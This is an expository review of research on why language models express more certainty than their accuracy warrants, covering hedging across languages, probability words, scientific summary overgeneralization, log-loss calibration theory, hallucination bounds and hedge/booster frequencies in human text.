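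The widest comparison of this kind, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses numerical ratings instead of wording. The researchers asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and, on eight multiple-choice tasks, compared the ratings with the token probability of the chosen option. Over individual questions, the correlation averaged 0.135. It was weak partly because many models gave ratings in a narrow band near the top of the scale and the probabilities of post-trained models were clustered close to 1, which left little variation to correlate. Post-trained models' ratings were also worse calibrated than base models' (an expected calibration error of 0.29 against 0.19). Adding approval or criticism before the question tended to raise the ratings without bringing them closer to the probabilities.

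### Language and rank

If a model's expressions of certainty follow its accuracy so loosely, something else must influence them, and one candidate is human custom, which differs between languages. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers routinely hedge, while German and Mandarin speakers use more boosters, which are words that emphasize certainty. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, put the same 7,494 MMLU questions to three models in five languages. GPT-4o followed the human pattern. In Japanese, 59% of its markers of certainty or doubt were weak ones such as "I think", whereas strong markers made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

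Translating a chemistry question into Japanese doesn't change its content, so the difference between languages looks like copying from human text. But some of the difference could have come from the prompts, which contained ten example answers with phrases that native speakers had supplied. Half of the examples in every language expressed certainty and half expressed doubt, so the models did not take the balance directly from the prompt. However, a phrase that a Mandarin speaker offers as doubtful may be stronger than its Japanese counterpart.

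A comparison of error rates shows that the boosters were more informative in GPT-4o than in the weaker models. The last column comes from a version of the Marvin task in which bilingual participants answered in English and one other language.

| Language | GPT-4o wrong, all answers | GPT-4o wrong, boosted answers | Readers relied on boosted openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 11% | 66% |
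| French | 24% | 16% | 55% |
| German | 22% | 15% | 62% |
| Japanese | 23% | 15% | 79% |
| Mandarin | 24% | 18% | not tested |

GPT-4o's answers were six to eight percentage points less likely to be wrong when they contained a booster. For Llama 3.1 8B, a booster made almost no difference. In German, 77% of all that model's answers were wrong, as were 77% of those with a booster.

Rathi and colleagues found that readers were less safe in Japanese than in English, even though the models hedge more in Japanese. The bilingual participants relied more often on both hedged and boosted answers in Japanese. They relied more on hedged answers presumably because a hedge is less informative where hedging is common. For GPT-4o, the chance that a reader accepts a boosted answer that is wrong (the reliance rate multiplied by the error rate) was 12% in Japanese and 7% in English. A model can therefore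 copy a community's hedging faithfully without protecting its readers any better.

People are also more likely to soften a claim in front of a boss or a teacher. Ulmer and colleagues tested whether models do something similar. They asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 250 trivia questions and gave them roles, such as an employee who wants to impress a boss, a suspect trying to dispel an interrogator's suspicion, or a citizen before a monarch. With no role, most models either didn't say how confident they were or did so using only words or only numbers. When the role placed them in a strict hierarchy, they nearly always expressed a degree of confidence, often in both words and numbers.

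The questions were identical in every role, but calibration changed greatly, and the error of the stated numbers reached 44% in the worst case. For the wording, Ulmer and colleagues used a statistic called Yule's Y. Let a and b be the numbers of right and wrong answers with boosters, and c and d the numbers of right and wrong answers with hedges. Then

Y = (√(a × d) − √(b × c)) / (√(a × d) + √(b × c)).

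Y is 1 if boosters come only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, 0 if the markers are unrelated to correctness, and −1 if the pattern is fully reversed. The pooled accuracies from Zhou and colleagues, 53% and 32%, give a Y of about 0.2. In the role experiment, Y ranged from 1 to −1, depending on the model and the role. Some of these extremes may rest on only a few answers, since a model that seldom hedges provides few cases. Even so, a marker that changes with the listener's rank serves a social purpose, and a user who reads it as a report of certainty will be misled.

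### How people and models read probability words

Models could also overstate certainty if they attached different probabilities to words like "likely" than people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested this in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* with 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times to convert each of eleven such expressions into a number from 0 to 100, then compared the averages with pooled results from 20 studies of people.

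The models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave almost exactly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, the models' numbers were somewhat higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people, and is also the word on which people disagree most with each other. The models were more consistent than people on "likely" and "unlikely", whose numbers should add up to roughly 100. They added up to 96 for the models and 85 for people.

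This upward shift would make models sound less certain than they should, if it affected their writing at all. When a model uses "possible" for a 51% chance, the typical reader will take it to mean 37%. Misinterpreting these words is therefore a poor explanation for models' overconfidence. But a model could define a word well and still use it badly, so we also need to test how models use these words.

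In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used earlier studies of people to assign certainty values to 115 expressions, from 0 for "impossible" to 0.99 for "definite". Each value was based on an average of 336 ratings. They then used these values to score the wording of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school math, where more confident wording went with slightly more errors.

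Next, Duan and colleagues fitted a new set of values to the models' own behavior, by choosing the values that minimize the average of

−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c).

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the average value of the markers in that answer. If every answer contained exactly one marker, the best value for a marker would be the share of answers containing it that were right. The method also pulls phrases with similar meanings toward similar values, because some phrases are rare. The fitted values differed substantially from the human ones, and the value for "possible" was again higher for models than for people. But the instability that Liu and colleagues found applies here too. A strong model will usually be right on easy questions whatever it writes, so a high value for "possible" may reflect how easy the questions were more than how the model uses the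 word.

### Where models exceed human writers and where they match them

None of the studies of quiz answers compared the models' wording with that of people answering the same questions. Two comparisons exist for longer texts, and their results vary with the kind of certainty.

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by recent models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It separated genuine markers, which tie a claim to its evidence ("some studies suggest", "may"), from performed hesitancy, which sounds cautious without qualifying a specific claim, such as a remark that a matter is complex. Models used 0.24 genuine markers per sentence, between experts (0.28) and non-experts (0.18). Their rate of performed hesitancy was 0.11 per sentence, about double that of either human group. They also ended 24% of their essays on an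 open question, compared with 3% for experts and 8% for non-experts.

Bakhshi had told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which helps explain the result. He also used a language model to label the markers and didn't systematically check its labels against human ones. With those reservations, the essays show that models can hedge about as often as people in a genre where people hedge a lot, so a lack of vocabulary doesn't explain why they rarely hedge in quiz answers.

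Models most clearly overstate more than people do when they summarize science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for three ways in which a summary can claim more than its source. It can drop a quantity, so that a finding about some patients becomes a finding about patients in general. It can change a result from the past tense to the present, as if it held beyond the study. Or it can turn a finding into a recommendation. For 100 medical articles, they also compared the models' summaries with expert summaries from the digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds that a model's summary contained at least one such broad conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

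The present tense is a convention in many summaries, so not every broad conclusion is a false one. That can't account for the gap, though, since the experts were writing summaries too. Setting the models' temperature, which controls how random their word choice is, to zero instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Asking for accuracy was less successful. In a separate test on 100 medical abstracts, these shares of texts contained a broad conclusion:

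| Text | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Human habits could explain some of this. Peters and Chin-Yee cite studies in which scientists and science reporters also often overgeneralized, and models may have learned to summarize more from press releases and news stories than from expert summaries. Yet summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in the full analysis, though the comparison with human experts did not include these models. Developers presumably train their models on much the same journals and news sites, so if one company's models stay close to the source while another's broaden most of what they summarize, shared human text cannot be the whole explanation.

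## What next-word prediction should pass on from human text

Human text may still explain part of the problem. Pretraining has a precise mathematical goal, so we can work out what a model that came close to it would learn from people who overstate their certainty and from people who don't.

### Why log loss favors honest probabilities

Researchers call the pretraining penalty log loss because it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. It is a proper scoring rule, like the rule under which Moore and Healy paid their quiz-takers. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes, and as strictly proper if any other report gives her a worse expected score.

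Suppose a certain opening can continue in only two ways. A share q of texts continue with "yes" and the rest with "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of p. Its average loss is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

and the slope of this curve is

dL/dp = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The loss falls as p rises toward q and increases once p passes q, so it is lowest when p equals q. If 90% of the texts continue with "yes", a model that gives "yes" a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.33, using natural logarithms. At 60% the loss is 0.55, and at 99% it is 0.47. The loss is therefore higher when the model is either too certain or not certain enough, and the same is true with a hundred thousand possible tokens instead of two.

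### Calibrated about text, not about truth

An ideal predictor is therefore calibrated, but only about which words come next. Truth affects its predictions only to the extent that writers tend to write true things. If four out of five texts that mention a popular myth repeat it as fact, the ideal predictor assigns an 80% probability to the next such text doing the same. Kalai and colleagues (2025) list such copied errors among the causes of falsehoods in base models, and note that post-training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

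The same goes for expressions of certainty. In the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues, the weakest students were right on 34% of the hard questions but 68% confident on average. An ideal predictor trained on a record of their responses would match both figures, and correcting their overconfidence would raise its loss.

Log loss doesn't reward exaggeration. If writers use "certainly" in 5% of their answers, a model that uses it in 10% has a higher loss than one that uses it in 5%. Copying alone should therefore leave a model about as overconfident as the people it learned from, but GPT-4o was far more overconfident than the people who answered the same questions.

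### When the writers know more than the model

A model can be more overconfident than the people who wrote its training text, even without exaggerating their certainty, if it lacks information they had. Suppose people answer 1,000 questions about their own families and home towns. They begin 500 of the answers with "I'm certain", and 450 of those are right. If readers take the phrase to mean about 90% confidence, the writers are well calibrated when they use it.

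A model trained on these answers learns to begin half of its own with "I'm certain". But it has learned the answers to only 60% of the questions, and for the rest it produces a plausible guess that is almost never right.

| | Answers with "I'm certain" | Right | Accuracy | Excess over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 500 | 450 | 90% | 0 points |
| Model | 500 | 300 | 60% | 30 points |

In the simplest form of borrowed certainty, the model uses the phrase exactly as often as the writers did and is overconfident by 30 points, even though the writers were honest.

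More training of the same kind would not help. On the 400 questions that the model can't answer, the writers still wrote "I'm certain" half the time. A model that gives the phrase a 50% probability there has an average loss of 0.69 on that choice. Lowering the probability to 10% would make its answers more candid but raise the loss to 1.20. This is because log loss measures how well the model predicts the writer's words, and the writer had no reason to hedge. Some later training methods use a scoring rule based on whether the answer is true, which would reward the hedge.

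The example assumes that gaps in the model's knowledge are equally common on questions where the writers were sure and questions where they weren't. If obscure questions were hard for both the writers and the model, the model would copy some hedges onto answers where they were warranted, and the excess would be smaller than 30 points. But many obscure facts, such as those in obituaries, are written about only by people who know them.

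A post on the Alignment Forum, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, makes the general argument for any system trained to imitate people. Let x be what a person writes and h something the person knew but the model can't see. A good imitator must match

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), summed over all possible h.

Drawing x from this formula is equivalent to guessing h and then writing as someone who had observed h would. For the birthday question, the model in effect picks a plausible date at random, then writes like a relative who remembers that date.

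The post adds that skill matters as well as information. If a person is good at mental arithmetic, a model that imitates her will use a calculator as rarely as she does, even if it is much worse at arithmetic. Conversely, a model that knows more than the people who wrote its training text will copy doubts it doesn't need, so greater knowledge doesn't cure the problem and could turn overconfidence into underconfidence. A present-day model probably knows more chemistry than most people who discuss it on forums, so imitating them should make the model too hesitant about chemistry. By this argument, a model should be overconfident only where the writers were better informed than it is.

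In the table's example, the model's wording is badly calibrated, but its probabilities may still be well calibrated. On a question it can't answer, it may give each of many possible answers a small probability, which accurately reflects its uncertainty. If asked repeatedly, it will give different answers in the same confident tone, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the three birthdays.

### Guesses that become evidence

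Once a model writes a guess, the guess becomes part of the text it continues. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* how this can create false certainty even in a perfect predictor.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model is trained on records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The model does well as a predictor. It gives each box a 50% probability, and when the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

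Now let the model choose. It picks box 1 half the time, because experts did, and then calculates

P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1,

just as it did for the expert. The real chance is 1/2. The calculation treats a coin toss as an informed choice, and Ortega and colleagues call the result self-delusion. To avoid it, the model would have to treat its own choice as an intervention, which reveals nothing about where the prize is:

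P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2.

The error can build up. In another example, the expert usually plays the best of five slot-machine arms, which pays out 75% of the time, while the others pay out 25%. In one run, a model that treated its own past choices as evidence played the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it ended up on the best arm in all three runs shown in the paper.

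A language model's choices are words. Suppose that when people comment on a birthday stated earlier in a text, they confirm it 90% of the time. A model gives "3 July" a probability of 5%, happens to write it, and a user asks how sure it is. Because the conversation now contains a stated birthday, a model that predicts human text accurately would give a confident reply a probability of about 90%, although it gave the date only 5%.

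This could explain why GPT-4o, in the study by Xu and colleagues, was much more confident when it rated answers it had just given than when it predicted its score beforehand. Nobody has shown that it does, and GPT-4o's post-training could also have produced the gap.

Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text already shows what the writer knew. If a user has pasted in the obituary, the model's own statement of the date adds no false evidence. The effect is largest when the context contains little information, which is also when the model is most likely to be guessing. They add that if a model's output is included in the next round of training text, it will confirm the earlier delusions.

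Real models don't always rely on what they have written. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that planted errors in models' written reasoning, such as a statement that a wrong option was clearly right, and then let the models continue. They corrected the error in 27% of the continuations. In the rest, they either ignored it and reached the right answer or adopted it and got the answer wrong. The planted errors were cruder than the mistakes models make themselves, so the correction rate for natural mistakes could be quite different.

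### From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers

Log loss scores tokens, but users care about answers, and the same answer, such as Paris, can be worded in many ways. A model with calibrated token probabilities therefore isn't obviously calibrated about its answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why base models often are calibrated about their answers.

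They begin by grouping answers by meaning. The probability of a group is the total probability of all the wordings in it:

P(group | question) = Σ p(answer | question), summed over the answers in the group.

To estimate the model's confidence, they draw 50 responses to each question and sort them into groups, using simple text rules for most of the math answers and another model for the rest. The confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 responses name Paris, the confidence is 70%, and it is calibrated if the largest group is right for 70% of the questions with that confidence.

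The next step connects calibration with the loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. A simple change would then improve its predictions: whenever the largest group has 70%, shrink the probability of every answer in it until they add up to 60%, and scale up all other answers to fill the remaining 40%. The average loss would change by

0.6 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.092 − 0.115 = −0.023.

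Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over groups of answers if and only if no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. The proof builds on *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), which established a similar equivalence for predictors in general. That earlier result matters because no real model reaches the lowest possible loss. A mediocre predictor can still be calibrated, as long as simple corrections to its confidence wouldn't reduce its loss.

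Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining does produce such a model, leaving no easy improvement unmade. An earlier theorem partly supports this assumption. It shows that if a small network could make a certain correction, the best network of a slightly larger size doesn't need it. But training might not find that best network. They also note that developers of language models usually watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises, while developers of image classifiers often continue past that point, which may be why some image classifiers are severely overconfident.

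The last step is to determine when the correction is easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to adjust its first word, before any of the answer exists. This requires it to predict how likely it is to end up at "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these predictions are available throughout the answer, a small addition to the network is enough to make the correction, but they don't prove that training would find that addition.

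| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated over groups of answers exactly when no adjustment of its confidence reduces its loss | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unmade | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can foresee its own answers | Conjectured, with a proof that a small circuit could represent it |
| Base models are calibrated when they can foresee their own answers from the question alone | Conjectured, with support from experiments |

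A model doesn't need to know the right answer to predict how it will answer. If its responses will be spread over eight different dates, it only needs to predict that spread.

### Tests with and without written reasoning

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. This prediction doesn't extend to models trained on preferences or rewards, because that training doesn't minimize log loss. It also doesn't extend to models that reason in writing before they answer, because they usually can't predict which answer they will reach.

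Nakkiran and colleagues checked these predictions in more than 650 tests, using open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families with half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Two of the question sets covered general facts, and two contained math problems. One of the general-fact sets was chosen to be hard for GPT-4o. Every prompt included five example answers, which showed the model whether to reply with a short phrase, a full sentence or, for math only, written reasoning.

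| | Direct answer | Written reasoning (math) |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Well calibrated in nearly all tests | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often miscalibrated, mostly overconfident | Underconfident on grade-school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a phrase or a sentence. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. This fits the theory, which requires a model to be able to predict its own answers but not to get them right.

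Base models that reasoned in writing were underconfident partly because the researchers measured confidence as the share of 50 attempts that gave the most common final answer. On grade-school math, that answer was almost always right, but many attempts gave other answers. If 30 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones, the model's confidence is only 60%, even if its most common answer is right nearly every time.

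In one comparison, a Mistral base model and a version trained on example answers were both fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained with direct preference optimization was much worse. The theory predicts this difference because training on example answers uses log loss, but a single family of models is weak evidence for it.

The researchers also tested the condition about foresight directly. They trained small add-ons to five sizes of Qwen2.5 to predict, from a math question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. Models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. However, nearly all the poorly calibrated cases involved written reasoning, so something else about written reasoning could explain the result. A correlation among direct answers alone would have been more convincing.

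These results count against one version of inheritance, in which human text makes base models too sure of their answers. If that had happened, their responses should have agreed with each other more often than they were right. For ordinary factual questions, including hard ones, they didn't. But Nakkiran and colleagues measured only how often the responses agreed, not the models' stated confidence or wording, where both copied overstatement and borrowed certainty should appear.

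The theory also applies only where most of the answers in the training text are correct. The researchers expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. If most writers share a mistake, a model that predicts their text well will repeat it in most of its 50 responses and be confidently wrong by this measure too.

### Why a calibrated model still produces falsehoods

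Even a perfectly calibrated model trained on error-free text must sometimes produce falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for what they call arbitrary facts, which no one could infer from a rule, such as a stranger's birthday or what someone had for lunch last Tuesday.

The proof uses an old statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a body of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of the birthday mentions in new text of the same kind will be of birthdays missing from the sample. A calibrated model must match this rate, so about 20% of the birthdays it writes must be new to it. But it can't tell which new birthdays are true, and each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so almost all of that 20% will be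 false.

In the paper's simplest version, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%, where n is the number of training documents:

falsehood rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true claims / false claims) − 7/√n.

This version is useless for birthdays because there are 364 false dates for each true one, which makes the third term 0.82, far more than 20%. The formula is useful only where false claims outnumber true ones by many thousands to one, as they do for claims about what people ate for lunch.

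The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues repairs this, and also allows for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer. For birthdays, its bound is

falsehood rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration,

where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and a share of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model would give false birthdays at least 18% of the time. Miscalibration here means a gap, at a single threshold, between how much of the real text and how much of the model's own output the model rates as more likely than that threshold. If there were a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss, so pretraining should keep it small.

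Kalai and Vempala assume that documents are independent draws from a world that doesn't change, that each contains at most one fact, that every fact is true, and that there is no prompt. Most of these simplifications make the model's task easier, so real falsehood rates could well be higher. But Kalai and Vempala concede that real text might also lower the rate, for instance because documents contain several facts.

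The proof also assumes that false claims greatly outnumber true ones and that, after training, every unseen claim looks about equally likely. The second assumption fails if someone eats the same lunch every day, because a model can then infer the next one. *Innovation* (2026) examines a version that requires unseen claims to be equally likely to be true, but not equally common in text. In that version, the error term grows with the amount of training text until the bound no longer rules anything out.

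No proof could set a much higher minimum falsehood rate in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple procedure that repeats facts from the training text most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen claim at random. This procedure is almost perfectly calibrated, and its falsehood rate is no higher than the share of facts that appear only once in the training text.

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the falsehood rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The falsehood rate rose only half as fast as that share because miscalibration rose too, which the bound allows. When they gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, the models became less calibrated and,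 in some cases, produced half as many falsehoods.

The theorem does not mean that an assistant must state falsehoods. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never be wrong, though it would predict text terribly. The theorem also does not cover facts that appear many times or follow from rules. Titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala think that invented references must have another cause, such as a model too small to store all the real titles.

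The bound also counts only falsehoods and doesn't measure how certain they sound. A calibrated model may spread its probability over hundreds of dates and still state the one it draws without hedging. Kalai and Vempala note in a footnote that a sentence is unlikely to end with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if the training text has no such retractions.

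## Counts of certainty and hedging in training text

A language model that predicts text well uses words of certainty and doubt about as often as they appear in its training text. Researchers can count these words in large bodies of text, but the counts are hard to interpret because writers choose such words for many reasons besides how sure they are.

### What writers use hedges and boosters for

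A teacher who tells a student "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" may have no doubt about it and say "might" only to be polite. Ulmer and colleagues use this sentence as an example and cite the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson (1978) on hedging as politeness. Hedges also limit blame. If the deadline turns out not to be tomorrow, someone who was "sure" it was looks worse than someone who thought it might be. Listeners seem to allow for such motives. In one experiment that Ulmer and colleagues describe, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common.

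Boosters also have social uses. Hyland points out in *Disciplines and Discourses* that they help to persuade and can signal that writer and reader belong to the same group. A sociologist he interviewed described building "a façade of authority" and added, "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say." A biologist, by contrast, said that colleagues discourage bold claims because a journal may not publish them.

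Hyland also counted markers in 240 research articles, 30 from each of eight disciplines, and checked every hit to make sure it worked as a marker. He found 14.5 hedges and 5.8 boosters per 1,000 words. Disciplines with more hedges also tended to have more boosters, with a correlation of about 0.66 across the eight, whereas we would expect them to have fewer if these words simply reported belief. Philosophers used the most boosters and the second-most hedges, while electronic engineers used few of either. Hyland's explanation is that writers in the humanities have to persuade readers of an interpretation, whereas scientists can rely on shared methods and keep themselves out of the text. In an earlier study of 56 papers, *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge* (1998), he also attributed the differences to the conventions of each discipline.

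Zou and Hyland's *Reworking research* came closer to an experiment by comparing 30 social science journal articles with 30 blog posts in which the same authors presented the same research. The evidence was the same, but the blog posts contained more hedges and more boosters. Zou and Hyland suggest that bloggers hedge because strangers can attack them in the comments, and boost because lay readers won't otherwise see why a finding matters. Part of the difference may also arise because journal articles contain long descriptions of methods, which leave little to hedge or boost.

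Conventions also change over time. Yang and Guo, in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing* (2025), counted hedges and boosters in articles from 1960, 1990 and 2020. Hedges fell by 37% to 40% in each of the four disciplines. Boosters fell by about a third in education and history but hardly at all in physics and mechanical engineering.

| Text | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words |
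|---|---|---|
| Philosophy articles (Hyland) | 18.5 | 9.7 |
| Biology articles (Hyland) | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Electronic engineering articles (Hyland) | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Social science articles (Zou and Hyland) | 20.6 | 12.2 |
| Blog posts by the same authors (Zou and Hyland) | 24.8 | 15.0 |
| Education articles, 1960 (Yang and Guo) | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| Education articles, 2020 (Yang and Guo) | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Physics articles, 1960 (Yang and Guo) | 11.8 | 9.0 |
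| Physics articles, 2020 (Yang and Guo) | 7.1 | 8.4 |

Physicists' growing certainty about their results is unlikely to explain the whole 40% drop in their hedging over sixty years. Yang and Guo attribute the decline to a growing preference for an objective, data-based style. Recent articles therefore contain more unhedged statements for a language model to learn from, whether or not their writers know more than their predecessors did.

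Rates from different studies are only loosely comparable, because each study uses its own word list. In mechanical engineering, Hyland found more hedges than boosters, while Yang and Guo found slightly more boosters than hedges in articles from 1990. One likely reason is that Yang and Guo count superlatives such as "best" and "largest" as boosters.

### Fifty ways to begin an answer

Research on how language models respond to these words began with small insertions into prompts. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added the opening of an answer to trivia questions, so that "What is the capital of France?" became "What is the capital of France? I think it's…", and had the model continue. They tested fifty openings, from "I'm certain it's" to "I wouldn't put money on it but maybe it's", on about 650 questions from four sets. Their main model was the largest version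 of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The results are dated but still useful because it was a base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

GPT-3 was right less often after a confident opening than after a hedged one. Its accuracy was 40% after boosters, such as "I'm certain it's", and 47% after hedges, such as "I would need to double check but maybe it's". On one question set, accuracy was 42% after the first of those phrases and 56% after the second. The difference was smaller in GPT-4, which was right 79% of the time after boosters and 82% after hedges.

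How predictable an opening was had almost no correlation with GPT-3's accuracy (−0.03), so odd phrasing alone did not explain the result. After a hedge, GPT-3 spread its probability slightly more evenly over the alternatives, and when it answered correctly, it usually gave the correct answer slightly less probability than after a booster. It therefore responded to hedges, at least faintly, as signs of doubt, even though it was right more often after them.

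Accuracy fell most after openings with verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. "We realize it's…" led to only 14% right answers about capital cities, while many other openings led to 100%. This is probably because people often use "We realize it's" to begin apologies and concessions, but hardly ever to answer a quiz question. The test for odd phrasing would miss this because it measured how common a phrase was overall, not how often an answer followed it.

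### Questions, answers and "100%"

To find out why certainty hurt performance, Zhou and colleagues counted twelve phrases in the Stack Exchange portion of the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites. Boosters, which express certainty, appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. Hedges, which express doubt, were more common in answers, appearing 436 times per million words compared with 222 in questions.

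The breakdown by phrase makes half of this result look much weaker.

| Phrases per million words | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I know" | 245 | 69 |
| Six other boosters, such as "I'm sure" and "it must be" | 34 | 35 |
| "I think" | 162 | 303 |
| Four other hedges, such as "it could be" and "maybe it's" | 60 | 134 |

The difference in boosters between questions and answers disappears when "I know" is excluded. Someone who writes "I know how to sort a list, but…" is saying what they know before asking about what they don't, which is hardly overconfidence. The difference in hedges is more robust, because it remains when "I think" is excluded.

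Writers often used even the clearer phrases for purposes other than expressing certainty or doubt. Zhou and colleagues coded 100 samples of two expressions by hand. In questions, writers used "I'm sure" 34 times to admit ignorance or to show that they belonged to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In answers, writers used "I think" 25 times to give an instruction or a correction politely. A keyword count would record these uses of "I'm sure" as certainty and these uses of "I think" as doubt.

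Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they put percentages into the openings. GPT-3 usually did best with figures between 70% and 90% and worse with 100%. On one set of questions, it answered correctly only 57% of the time after "I'm 90% sure it's…". They then read 100 uses of "100%" on Stack Exchange, leaving out computer code. In 44 of them the writer negated the figure, and half of those were expressions of doubt such as "I'm not 100% sure". Only three expressed complete certainty. A model trained on these posts could well learn to associate "100%" with doubt.

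These findings complicate the claim that models are overconfident because their training text is. In the Stack Exchange answers, which resemble an assistant's replies more than most text does, the listed hedges outnumbered the boosters by about four to one. Research articles also usually contain more hedges than boosters. A model that copied such writers should hedge more often than it boosts, and the base models in *Relying on the Unreliable*, the 2024 study of deployed models' wording, did so. The assistants in the same study mostly used more boosters than hedges, a pattern that is unlikely to come from text of this kind.

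Most sentences in most genres are plain statements, with no marker of certainty or doubt. The five hedges together appeared only about once in every 2,300 words of answers, though a longer list would find more. If a model inherits a tone of certainty from its training text, that tone probably comes from plain statements rather than from phrases like "I'm certain".

### Teaching and testing the same words

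Zhou and colleagues also tried to teach GPT-3 to use markers itself by putting about 50 example answers in the prompt. In one version, the examples included a hedge whenever the model had given the right answer a probability below 50%. In another, they included a booster whenever that probability was above 50%. GPT-3 learned to use hedges better than boosters. Its hedged answers were right 74% of the time and its unhedged ones 83%, whereas answers with and without a booster were right about equally often (80% and 79%). This would be expected if boosters in the training text were only weakly related to whether a claim is true, but 100 test questions are too few to establish that.

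In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) added certainty markers to statements instead of answers, using open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model a set of sentences that differed only in one fact, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They converted the sentences' probabilities into shares that add up to 100% and took the largest as the model's confidence. Then they added "possibly" or "certainly" before the verb and measured the confidence again.

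"Possibly" improved calibration fairly consistently, mostly by reducing overconfidence. Numerical hedges such as "I'm 0% confident that…" had smaller and more erratic effects, perhaps because people rarely write them. "Certainly" also lowered overconfidence in two post-trained Gemma 3 models, although it should have raised confidence. This resembles the 2023 pattern, in which models responded to hedges roughly as a reader would but responded unpredictably to boosters.

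Without any marker, most of these models were overconfident, although Nakkiran and colleagues had found base models well calibrated when those models answered directly. The difference in methods probably matters, because Kissling and colleagues divided all the probability among a short list of answers, and the calibration error generally shrank as they lengthened the list, most of all in the smallest models.

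### Do models favor the markers that text favors?

Ulmer and colleagues compared how often markers of certainty and hedging appear in human text and in models' answers. Developers of commercial models don't publish their training text, so the researchers used substitutes: 10,000 news articles, 50,000 Reddit comments, 1,000 scientific papers and 500 old books from Project Gutenberg. The frequency of both markers and percentages varied a lot by genre. "100" was extremely common in news articles, often in quotes from people expressing complete certainty, and "50" was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

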